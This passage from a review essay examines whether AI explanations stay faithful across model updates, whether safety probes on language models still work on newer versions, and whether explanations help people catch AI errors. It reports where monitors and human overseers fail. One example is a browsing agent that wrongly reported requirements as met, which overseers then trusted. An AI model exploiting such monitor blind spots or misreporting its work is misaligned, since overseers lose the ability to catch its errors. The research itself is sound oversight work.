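| 3 | 3.9% | 3.0% | 0.2% | 0.77 |
| 4 | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.2% | 0.72 |

The old explanations had 23% to 28% less effect than the new ones. Ozechi gives the difference as roughly 25% to 30%. The old explanations still had about 14 to 16 times the effect of random features, and they did not get steadily worse as the data moved further from the training period.

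Ozechi also examined the structure of the fixed detector's explanations, which barely changed. The five highest-ranked features held 18% of the total importance in the first window and 17% in the last, and feature rankings in consecutive windows had correlations of 0.81 to 0.83. On their own, these figures give little reason to worry about using the old explanations for a new detector.

Explanations can also become less faithful even if nobody updates the model. When Ozechi tested a fixed detector's explanations against its own decisions, the effect of the top five features fell from 3.5% in the first window to 3.2% in the last, a relative decline of 9%. These were fresh explanations of new transactions, so the decline means that the method described the detector's decisions slightly less well on the new kind of input. An explanation of one past transaction cannot decay this way, because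 neither the detector nor the transaction has changed.

The study covers one data set, one type of model and one explanation method. The gap between old and new explanations was almost as large in the first window as in the last, so it may come from switching to any other detector rather than from drift. Isolation forests split at random, so even a second forest trained on the original data would not match the first exactly. Comparing two such forests would show how much of the gap comes from chance. The study also describes the retrained detectors inconsistently. According to the methods section, each was trained on a single window, but according to the section on transfer, each was trained on all data up to that window.

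These results don't establish Ozechi's conclusion that detection metrics do not reveal a loss of faithfulness, because the fixed detector also became worse at finding fraud. Its F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Someone monitoring performance would have known something was wrong, though not that it affected the explanations.

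Even with the new explanations, a fraud analyst who sees a list of the top five features learns about only a small part of the calculation, because replacing those features changed the score by only about 4%. Ozechi's advice to regenerate explanations after every update seems right despite these doubts. This takes little effort, and a company that also stores the old model with its old explanations can still account for past decisions.

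### What a stable explanation proves

Engineers who update a model often would like a number for how much its explanations have changed. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, uses a simple one for language models during fine-tuning. For a fixed set of inputs, he computes attributions at each checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. He drops the signs of the scores and scales them so that they sum to 1 for each input. The change between two checkpoints is

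D = average over inputs of (1 − ρ),

where ρ is the rank correlation between the old and new scores. D is 0 if the features keep their order and 2 if the order is reversed everywhere.

Sengupta and colleagues also define a version of their reliability index, 1/(1 + Δ), for model updates, where Δ is the distance between the attributions from two checkpoints or from two training runs with different random seeds. They allow several distance measures, and the choice matters. Suppose version A of a braking model gives the attributions in the top row for some input, and an engineer is considering two updates, B and C.

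| Version | Gap | Closing speed | Lane position | Weather | D, compared with A | Index, compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | – | – |
| B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.78 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.67 |

The index here uses straight-line distance. By rank correlation, B has changed and C has not, but by distance, C has changed more than B. An engineer concerned that the car is ignoring closing speed should worry about C, which D does not detect at all. Either number also needs a baseline, because methods such as SHAP often rely on random sampling and may give different scores when run twice on the same version.

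When a model's reasons change, a faithful explanation has to change with them, so a stable explanation is reassuring only if the reasons have stayed the same. Sengupta and colleagues list stability under small updates that preserve performance among the properties of a reliable explanation. But performance can stay the same while the reasons change, as when half of a braking score moved from the radar to the camera. An explanation method that gave the same scores for both versions would have looked reliable even though it was wrong about at least one of them.

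Conversely, measures of change can miss a real change. When the braking threshold rises from 20 to 25 metres, the attribution still gives the gap all of the credit, so after scaling, every measure of change is zero. As with the bank's loan, only the threshold changed, and the attribution doesn't include it.

An explanation may also become stable because the model has come to rely on a misleading cue. Dhayalkar fine-tuned two small language models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, to classify film reviews and to judge whether a sentence answers a question. In one experiment, he added an artificial word that gave away the correct label to 80% of the training examples, but to none of the validation examples. The share of attribution on this word peaked around the third of five rounds of training, at about the time the explanations met his test for stability. The best validation accuracy was only about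 1 to 4 percentage points lower than in training without the word. Someone who saw stable explanations and an accuracy between 85% and 91% might have stopped training there, even though the model relied on the artificial word.

His test for stability is also easy to pass. It requires the average change over two consecutive rounds to be no greater than the median change for the whole run. Five rounds give four changes, and if each is smaller than the last, the median is the average of the middle two. The explanations then always pass the test at the third round, even if they are still changing a lot. A threshold fixed in advance would be more informative.

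### Carrying probes to a new version

Developers use probes to monitor language models for things like harmful requests, and would prefer not to train a new probe for every release. Three papers from autumn 2026 give evidence on whether they need to.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models, which are language models not yet trained to act as assistants. He then applied each probe unchanged to the developer's chat version of its base model and to a distilled reasoning model, which DeepSeek had made by training the same base model on text written by its larger model R1. The probes' training prompts were hard to classify by vocabulary alone. For instance, they included both "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"

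The probes kept almost all their accuracy. Tsatsos measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUC was between 0.88 and 0.93 on the base models and changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the successors. On a separate set of prompts, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

This happened even though the models' internal activity had changed considerably, with the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one rotating by 17 to 35 degrees. In a simple model where the two classes form round clouds of equal size, a probe that points θ degrees away from the new direction keeps cos θ of the separation between them, or 87% at 30 degrees. On the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98%, more than their angles predicted in all four cases. Part of the rotation was probably at right angles to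 anything the probe measures. An engineer therefore can't tell from the angle alone whether a probe still works and has to test it on the new version.

AUC measures only how well a probe ranks prompts, but a monitor also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. At the default threshold, the probes on the base models wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, and those on the distilled models flagged 38% to 68%. As in the braking example, the order of the model's reactions stayed the same, but the point at which an alarm was justified moved. Thresholds also failed to carry over between sets of prompts, as one that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in the training set caught only 19% to 34% of those in the separate set.

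A probe has to be translated before it can be used on a less closely related model. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, studied 11 chat models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. For each of the 110 ordered pairs of a source and a target model, they ran the same unlabelled prompts through both and fitted a linear map from the source's activity to the target's. They then used the map to transfer tools built on the source to the target, including a probe for whether a film review is positive and a direction that scores candidate answers for correctness.

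| Prompts used to fit the map | Accuracy on reviews | Gain kept, science questions | Gain kept, questions about common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems only | 57.5% | Below zero | 15% |
| Ordinary questions in nine fields | 81.7% | 16% | 77% |
| Ordinary questions plus prompts like those the tool reads | 89.6% | 88% | 98% |

The target's own probe classified 89.5% of the reviews correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. "Gain kept" is the carried tool's improvement over simply asking the model, divided by the improvement from a native tool, meaning one built on the target itself. With suitable prompts, the carried tools were almost as good as native ones, even though they used no labelled examples for the target model. When carried between base and chat models, they kept 93% to 101% of the native effect on reviews and misconceptions and 61% to 92% on science questions.

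The 16% for science questions is surprising, because the ordinary prompts included 600 questions from the same source. But those were questions alone, and the correctness tool reads a question followed by a candidate answer. The map had no data on how the two models represent answers. Armstrong and colleagues express this as a coverage score c between 0 and 1, which measures how much of the tool's direction lies where the map has data. If the two models correspond linearly there, the angle θ between the carried tool and the native one satisfies

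sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²),

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. For science questions, the average c was 0.58 with ordinary questions and 0.83 with suitable prompts added. Even in the best case, κ = 1, the formula allows an angle of up to 55 degrees with the first value and 34 degrees with the second.

Anyone who transfers a tool this way therefore has to know where it will be used. The prompts need no labels, but they must resemble the inputs the new model will receive in use. If an engineer fitted a map between two versions of a car's detector on frames from Arizona, relying on the transferred tool in Norwegian snow would be risky.

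Transfer also depends on which part of the computation the probe reads. A language model computes internal activity at every position in a text, and each position can draw only on earlier ones. When a question follows a passage, information about the passage has to travel through the later positions to the last one, where the model forms its answer. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared probes at these positions in six base models and the assistants developers had made from them. The task was to tell whether a person or an AI had written a German text.

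He measured accuracy by d′, the distance between the scores of the two classes in units of their spread. A d′ of 0 is chance, and 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76. At the positions of the text itself, moving a probe from one version to the other lowered d′ by no more than 0.15 on average at any depth. At the last position, it lowered d′ by 0.7 to 1.9 on average in the top third of the network. The result for the text positions is partly a ceiling effect, because many probes there made almost no mistakes and could get worse without it showing. But the loss was also small on short chat messages, where the probes were far from perfect.

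This may explain why Tsatsos's probes did so well. They read the last eight tokens of the request, with no question after it, and every version of a model has to represent a request's content. His probes also relied partly on alarming words, which an update is unlikely to disturb. A probe meant to detect what a model is about to do would have to read activity closer to the answer, where probes transfer less well.

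A probe that still scores well can mislead for another reason. Laubrock asked the same models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. He trained new probes on each version, so the results did not depend on whether probes transferred between versions. The table gives d′ (maximum 4.54) for some of the models.

| Model | Probe, base version | Probe, assistant | Answers, base version | Answers, assistant |
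|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.31 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The probes separated true statements from false ones perfectly or almost perfectly in every version, while the models' answers ranged from worse than chance to perfect. Before the update, Apertus rated false statements as more likely to be true than true ones, even though a probe on the same activity had a perfect score. Someone monitoring only the probe would have noticed no difference between that model and its successor.

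Laubrock located the change by copying activity between the base and fine-tuned versions. When he copied the fine-tuned version's activity into the base version of Apertus halfway through the network, at the positions after the statement, the base version became as accurate as the fine-tuned one. Copying the activity at the statement had no effect at that depth. Fine-tuning had therefore mainly changed how Apertus used the information, although in OLMo 2 it had also changed how earlier layers represented the statement.

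Probes trained in the same way before and after fine-tuning can also detect different things, even though an engineer might call both of them truth probes. In the base versions of Apertus and OLMo 2, a probe trained on simple statements without "not" got negated statements backwards. It apparently detected whether a city and a country belong together, and ignored the "not". After fine-tuning, a probe trained in the same way on the same statements ranked negated statements mostly correctly.

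Laubrock tested whether the models used what the probes detected by pushing the activity at the last position in the direction that separates true statements from false ones. In the fine-tuned versions of Apertus and OLMo 2, this shifted the answers the right way by more than control directions did. In the base versions it did not, although the probes were just as accurate there, and even a direction chosen because the answers vary along it passed only some of the comparisons. He treats the test as a consistency check and not as independent proof. Neither Tsatsos nor Armstrong and colleagues intervened with their probes, so it is unknown whether the new models use what those probes detect.

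## Whether explanations help people notice errors

Even a faithful explanation of the current model prevents harm only if someone acts on it, and some safety arguments depend on a person doing so. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers of medical AI to make their models' logic transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

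That person may need three abilities. In the car that brakes at the advertising board, the driver has to predict what the car will do, recognise that braking would be wrong, and press the accelerator before the car behind arrives. An explanation can help with only one of these. A driver who has learned that the detector looks for red octagons can predict the braking, but needs no explanation to see that the board is an advertisement.

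### Trust and satisfaction

Many studies measure how much people trust a system or like its explanations, which is easier than measuring any of the three abilities. In *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues showed 232 people videos of a simulated self-driving car. Each person saw nine scenarios in three versions: one with an accurate explanation, one that gave a false reason for the car's action, and one that misdescribed both the action and the reason. The car drove identically and lawfully in all three, but the false explanations lowered people's ratings of its driving ability, their comfort and their willingness to rely on it. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) reports that the ratings fell further when the explanation contained more errors.

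These ratings cannot show whether people can tell good driving from bad, because the driving had not become worse. A passenger might still reasonably treat a false explanation as a sign of a hidden fault. People's preferences can also differ from what helps them. Kaufman and colleagues cite an earlier simulator study by Koo and colleagues, in which drivers preferred to hear only why the car was acting but drove more safely when they heard both how and why.

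### Clinicians and a biased model

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at Michigan tested the second ability directly in a randomised experiment published in *JAMA*. They gave 457 clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each clinician was meant to diagnose two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions. Accuracy was 73.0% without AI, and the table shows how it changed with AI.

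| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered about 2.3 points of the loss from the biased model, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. This result is compatible with a moderate benefit, but even 7.2 points would not make up for the harm. Jabbour explains the problem in the University of Michigan article by saying that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. When part of a lung glows, as the red logo did, the viewer still has to work out whether the glow is a reason to believe the model.

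Heat maps added little in another experiment, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% when they also had a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counts this experiment among the most reliable in its field.

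### Higher averages and missed errors

Larger collections of experiments are more favourable to AI assistance, though not always to human supervision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

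The same researchers repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

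Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people gained more from AI when it gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This is evidence in favour of explanations, but they call the analysis exploratory because the experiments with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways. The result is also hard to use in a safety case, because a person and an AI can become more accurate together while the person catches fewer errors. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases. A person reviewing its answers corrects 4 of the 10 wrong ones but also spoils 9 of the right ones, so the pair gets 85 cases right. If a persuasive explanation then leads the person to accept every answer, the pair gets 90 right, but the person catches none of the AI's errors.

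### Over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a system's output even when it is wrong, and professionals do it too. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) asked 32 airline and other professional pilots to choose where to divert a simulated flight. In one scenario the destination had closed, there was no hurry, and the assistance system favoured Hanover. Hanover was running out of capacity because of heavy traffic, but the system had no traffic data, so the pilots had to think of this themselves.

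Six of the eight pilots who received AI recommendations chose Hanover without considering traffic, compared with one of the eight without AI support. That is six times the risk, but the groups were small, so the estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 39). The two pilots who received recommendations and did consider traffic had both ignored the recommendations and reasoned independently.

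The system marked an airport's shortcomings in yellow or red to make its evaluation transparent. The marks could describe the evaluation perfectly and still omit traffic, much as a faithful attribution in Tempe would have omitted the discarded tracking history. The system marked a slightly wet runway in Berlin in red, and many pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they judged the runway safe. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the marks from that of the recommendations, because every pilot who received recommendations also saw the marks.

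A plausible explanation can make over-reliance worse because people treat a sensible process as evidence of a correct result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports on people checking the work of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent. In one test, 12 people judged finished tasks using different summaries. When the agent's answer was wrong, they noticed 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements, although the tasks were not evenly balanced between the two summaries. People who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the process looked reasonable.

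The researchers then built a new display. It listed the requirements and the agent's assumptions, marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked it to the evidence. Another 12 people each judged four answers with the agent's standard log and four with the new display.

| | Standard log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time when they identified a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
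| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With so few people, the first two differences could easily be due to chance. The increase in misplaced confidence was large (g = 0.85), though its confidence interval only just excludes zero. The design helps explain this increase, because the marks were based on the agent's own account, and a requirement the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick.

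A plausible explanation is weak evidence that a decision is right if wrong decisions usually come with one too. Similarly, reasoning that doesn't mention a hint is weak evidence that a model didn't use one. Suppose 10% of an agent's decisions are wrong, and it gives plausible explanations for 95% of its right decisions and 80% of its wrong ones. A plausible explanation then lowers the probability of an error only from 10% to 8.6%. Language models write fluent reasons for almost anything, so a supervisor should probably not expect explanations to be much more informative than this unless someone has measured it.

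### What supervisors fail to check

People who supervise software agents can miss errors even when they work quite hard. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used a coding agent to complete short Python tasks. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. People found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. When they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

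The study shows where an explanation would have to help, although it did not compare different explanations. In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not. People did more than the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of those their checks were generic, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In five others, they produced output that exposed the defect but did not recognise what it meant.

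Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, though perhaps not for long. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is only suggestive.

Changing how people supervise an agent may also do more to prevent problematic actions than to help people correct them. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of supervision strategies for computer-use agents in which the strategy affected how often people encountered such actions more than how well they could correct them.

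### Designs that may help

Defenders of explanation reply that these experiments tested poor explanations, and some evidence supports them. In their review of earlier work, Zhang and colleagues report that showing a model's confidence has repeatedly improved people's decisions about when to rely on it. This works only if the confidence is well calibrated, so that about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right, for example. If a detector labeled the red logo a stop sign with 99% confidence, showing people that number would make their decisions worse.

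Another approach makes people commit to their own answer before they see the model's, or makes them wait. These methods reduce over-reliance, but users dislike them, and they are unsuitable for a driver about to crash. Zhang and colleagues tried a gentler version with their pilots, in which the system displayed possible problems at nearby airports during normal flight, without recommending any airport, so that pilots could plan before anything went wrong. Three of eight pilots who had this support as well as recommendations overlooked the traffic at Hanover, compared with six of eight who had recommendations alone. The difference is promising, but the sample is far too small to be conclusive.

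Most of the evidence for contrastive explanations, which compare the decision with an alternative, is about how people feel. The review of medical imaging describes an experiment in which 118 people saw counterfactual explanations or one of two kinds of attribution. The counterfactuals scored higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, the participants were not medical experts, and higher trust does not help when the model is wrong.

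Giving explanations only on request would avoid overwhelming people with text, but they would have to know what to ask. Participants in Dissanayake's study could question the coding agent at any time, but many asked nothing that would have exposed the defect.

Explanations seem most useful when they make claims that people can check independently. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers watched two agents direct simulated traffic on a display that marked which aircraft each agent considered relevant. One agent had marked an aircraft because a faster one was behind it. The controllers objected that the gap was closing at only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". At that speed, it takes five minutes to close one nautical mile. They could diagnose the agent as too cautious because the display used terms from their own work and they had the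 numbers to check the agent's reason. The controllers thought aloud during the sessions and there was no comparison group, so the study does not show how often they would have noticed the same mistake without the display.

### Explanations under time pressure

Even a good explanation is useless to someone who has no time to read it. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviews how long drivers take to resume control from an automated car. In 1,143 cases from four manufacturers, the average for each manufacturer ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. It also reports an average of 2.72 seconds for 520 cases from published research, with individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators, where researchers do much of this work.

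An attentive operator in Tempe would have had two to four seconds to react, and an average driver would need most of that time just to take over. A sentence that takes ten seconds to read cannot help in that situation. A car travelling at 30 metres per second would cover 300 metres before the driver finished reading it.

Information can still help if it reaches the driver before the emergency. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) put 48 drivers in a simulator and had the automation fail six times without warning. Some drivers saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, some saw its planned path, some saw both and some saw neither. In one failure, a pedestrian stepped out from behind an advertising board, and the display might show no box around the pedestrian or a planned path running through them.

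The boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation the most, while the planned path built the most trust. Wang and colleagues' analysis suggests that the displays improved takeovers by raising awareness, so a company that chose its display by surveying drivers' trust might choose the wrong one. However, drivers reported their own awareness, and a missing box helps only a driver who notices it is missing.

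The pilots' decision times are consistent with this. In an urgent medical emergency, pilots who had been able to prepare during normal flight before receiving a recommendation decided 82 seconds faster on average than those who received only the recommendation. The difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Many pilots in the first group already had an airport in mind and used the recommendation to confirm it, while the others had to start by checking the system's choice.

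The University of York's *interpretability requirements* say that end-users and accident investigators both need local explanations, while developers mainly need global ones and some local ones for unusual cases. According to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025), the European aviation regulator also separates explanations by audience: developers, users during operation, and organisations that govern and maintain the system afterwards.

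A driver and an investigator may therefore need explanations of the same decision in different forms. The frame-by-frame comparison that helps explain the Tempe collision would have been useless to the operator. An investigator also has time to test a plausible explanation by replaying the data, which guards against error much better than reading the explanation carefully. None of the experiments above tested investigators, who may over-rely on explanations in their own way if a convincing one makes them stop looking too soon.

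### When the system changes during use

People who use a system for months learn where it fails, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. A driver who knows the car brakes at a particular advertising board may keep a foot ready there. After the detector is retrained, the driver still expects an error that no longer happens and doesn't know about any new ones.

In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that an update could make an AI adviser more accurate but still make the person and adviser perform worse together, if the adviser began to make mistakes where people had learned to trust it. They did not test whether explaining the updates would help.

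None of the experiments on explanations above updated the system while people were using it. Jabbour's experiment came closest. The same clinicians saw predictions from both a standard and a biased model, but they had no time to learn how one model behaved before seeing the other's predictions. A direct test would let people work with version A of a detector until they could predict its errors, then replace it with version B. Some would receive an explanation of what had changed, some an explanation of each new decision, and some no explanation. The researchers would then measure how many of version B's new errors each group caught, and how soon.

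## Explanations as evidence in a worked safety case

An assessor reviewing a safety case has far more time than a driver or a clinician, and can ask what each explanation is evidence for. The claim that a model is sufficiently interpretable is separate from the claim that it is safe, and either can be true without the other. A small decision tree that detects stop signs by colour and edges, but never tests size, is easy to interpret and still makes the car brake for the advertising board. A network that nobody can explain might drive a billion kilometres without a serious error, which would be strong evidence that it was safe on those roads.

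### Arguing that a model is interpretable enough

Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, give engineers a template for arguing the interpretability claim. Its top goal is that the {model} is sufficiently {interpretable} in the intended {context}, where the braces mark blanks to fill in. "Interpretable" might mean that people can follow how the whole system works, or only that they can find out afterwards which inputs mattered to one decision.

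Three goals support the top one. The method must be right, meaning it explains the correct thing and is faithful enough for the purpose. The context must be right, which covers time, setting and audience. The format must suit the people who read it. A heat map of the red logo could meet all three goals for the engineers who debug the detector but none for the driver.

Ward and Habli apply the template to a DeepMind system that diagnoses disease from retinal scans. One neural network turns the scan into a map showing the type of tissue in each region. A second network uses the map to produce a diagnosis and a referral, with confidence levels. Clinicians normally work in much the same order, so they can follow the system's logic, although nobody has interpreted either network. The completed claim is that this logic is transparent to retinal clinicians, in the clinic, alongside each diagnosis.

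Ward and Habli call this explanation faithful by definition, because the system's structure is the explanation. This is more convincing than most claims of faithfulness, because the second network works from the map, so any information it uses from the scan has to pass through something a clinician can see. Unlike a driving model's sentence, the map holds enough detail for the next step to rely on it alone. A clinician can also compare the map with the scan and notice mislabelled tissue. But the map cannot explain why the second network gave this diagnosis for this map. The diagnosis might depend on tiny irregularities at the edges of regions that no clinician would look at.

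The argument ultimately rests on the map and the structure of the system as evidence. This evidence shows that an explanation exists and reaches the right people, but not that clinicians who see the map catch more wrong diagnoses. Jabbour's experiment with chest X-rays gives some reason to doubt that they do. Ward and Habli want engineers to evaluate how satisfying, faithful and relevant their explanations are, and they cite research in which explanations with high fidelity still misled users, but their example contains no such evaluation. They also leave for future work a more concrete link between interpretability and the other properties that a system needs. An assessor could therefore accept every step of this argument without learning anything about how often the system misses a disease.

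### A safety case for taking patients off a ventilator

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) uses explanations to argue for safety itself. A patient on invasive mechanical ventilation has a tube in the windpipe. If staff remove it too early, they may have to put it back urgently, but waiting too long causes needless discomfort and prolongs the risk of complications such as pneumonia. The researchers trained a convolutional neural network on intensive-care records to predict from 25 features whether a patient would be ready to have the tube removed within the next hour.

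The safety requirement is that "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely", where extubation means removing the breathing tube. This is much vaguer than the requirement that a detector find 95% of stop signs within 80 metres. Removing the tube too early causes different harms from removing it too late, and "timely" doesn't specify how many errors of each kind are acceptable.

The table lists the main goals of the argument. In Goal Structuring Notation, a diamond under a goal marks it as undeveloped, meaning that it still needs supporting argument or evidence.

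| Goal | Supports | Evidence offered | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| G0: The model meets the safety requirement | Top of the argument | G1 to G4 | Partial |
| G1: The data are complete, accurate, balanced, relevant and in the right format | G0 | None | Undeveloped |
| G2: The choice of algorithm weighs performance against explainability | G0 | Comparison of six models | Developed |
| G3: Training reflects the safety requirement | G0 | Influential examples | Needs more |
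| G4: Verification and validation show that the model meets the requirement | G0 | G5 to G7 | Partial |
| G5: The software is technically correct | G4 | None | Undeveloped |
| G6: The model performs well | G4 | Comparison of six models | Developed |
| G7: The model is clinically valid | G4 | G9 and G10 | Partial |
| G9: The model is robust | G7 | Counterfactuals for one patient | Needs more |
| G10: The model relies on clinically valid associations | G7 | Attributions, medical literature and clinicians' opinions | Developed |

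Explanations provide the evidence for G3, G9 and G10. The other developed goals, G2 and G6, both rest on a comparison of performance.

In that comparison, the convolutional network had an AUC of 0.923. Logistic regression scored 0.827, a support vector machine 0.826, a decision tree 0.808, an ordinary neural network 0.784 and a random forest 0.748. The convolutional network therefore ranks a patient who is ready below one who is not 7.7% of the time, and logistic regression does so 17.3% of the time. Choosing the readable model makes these errors more common, which is a fair answer to Rudin's doubt that readable models lose much accuracy when the data are meaningful measurements.

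An assessor might still question the comparison, because random forests usually beat single decision trees and the forest's low score suggests that the alternatives could have been tuned better. The comparison also supports G6 less well than G2, since it shows that the chosen network was the best of six but not that it was good enough. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold at which staff act, so it can't show how many patients would have the tube removed too early.

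### Choosing the patients to learn from

Jia and colleagues had to decide whether to train on patients who needed the tube back within 48 hours. Staff may have removed some of these patients' tubes too soon, and a network trained on those cases might learn the same mistake. The researchers trained one version with these patients and one without, and accuracy hardly differed. They then randomly picked a test patient on whom the two versions disagreed. The version trained without these patients correctly predicted that the test patient should stay on the ventilator, while the other predicted that the patient was ready to come off it.

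To find out why, they estimated how much each training patient z had influenced the error on the test patient t:

I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here L is the loss (the measure of error that training reduces), ∇L is its gradient with respect to the network's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. A positive value means giving z slightly more weight in training would increase the error on t.

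Suppose a model has a single parameter, θ = 0.6, which is the probability of being ready that it gives every patient. The loss is ½(θ − y)², where y is 1 for a patient who is ready and 0 for one who is not, so H is 1. The gradient is 0.6 for a test patient who is not ready and −0.4 for a training patient labelled "ready". The influence is −0.6 × (−0.4) = 0.24, so this training patient increased the error on the test patient.

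Three of the 15 most harmful training patients had failed extubation. Among the most influential patients with failed extubations, more were harmful than helpful. The researchers decided to exclude all patients with failed extubations from training.

The decision seems medically sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. It comes from one test patient, for whom the version trained with failures was wrong, and that version may have been right for others. Three out of 15 would also be unremarkable if about a fifth of the training patients had failed extubation, but Jia and colleagues do not report that share. They had already trained both versions, so they could have counted how often each was right across all the patients on whom the two disagreed. That count would have supported G3 directly, without any explanation. The influence scores would still help a team that did not know which patients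 were causing trouble, by showing it where to look.

The test data should include patients whose extubation fails, even if the training data do not. The hospital will use the network on such patients, because nobody can identify them in advance.

### Agreement with clinicians

For G10, the researchers averaged DeepLIFT attributions over the whole data set. A sedation and agitation scale ranked highest, followed by the fraction of oxygen in the air supplied, the ventilator's mode and two measures of airway pressure. Ethnicity, gender and age scored close to zero. The ranking agreed with a published checklist for taking patients off ventilators and with the opinions of the clinicians the researchers consulted.

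This agreement shows that the explanation is plausible, but not that it is faithful to the network. The argument for using DeepLIFT rests on general reasons, such as its ability to handle abrupt changes in the gradient, rather than on a test on this network. A harder test would show clinicians several rankings, including some from networks with random parameters, without telling them which ones were real. If they found reasons to approve of the random networks' rankings too, their approval of the real one would be weak evidence for the explanation.

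A feature can matter a great deal and still have an average score near zero. If age counted strongly towards readiness for half the patients and equally strongly against it for the other half, its signed scores would average to zero even though age mattered for every patient. The scores also depend on the reference input, for which the researchers set every feature to its lowest value in the data. Such a patient could hardly exist, and a different reference might give a different ranking.

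Even if the ranking were faithful, the network could combine the right features badly, or rely on them for a reason that makes its predictions less useful. For example, clinicians choose the ventilator's mode, and they may change it because they have already begun to take the patient off the machine. If the labels record when staff removed the tube, the network may partly be predicting what the staff are about to do. It would then score well on old records but add little to the staff's own judgement. In a safety case, this suspicion would be a defeater, a stated reason to doubt a claim or the evidence for it. The attributions count as support for G10, but perhaps they are most useful for raising this doubt, which accuracy figures would not have raised.

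The 2021 comparison by McDermid and colleagues, which also used this type of network, is the strongest illustration of what performance figures omit. Both networks had an AUC of 0.93 to 0.94 and gave high importance to the patient's alertness, but the second, which was slightly more accurate, gave more importance to age and gender than the first did. Computing the attributions that revealed this took a minute or two on a modest computer.

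The next step is to measure errors separately for different groups. Suppose two networks are each right for 87% of patients, half of whom are over 65. One might be right for 87% of each group, and the other for 91% of the younger patients and 83% of the older ones. That difference would belong in a safety case, and the attributions would be the reason someone looked for it. The attributions could also mislead, because networks that differ only in their random starting point can rank features differently. Training each network several times would show how much of the difference in attributions comes from chance.

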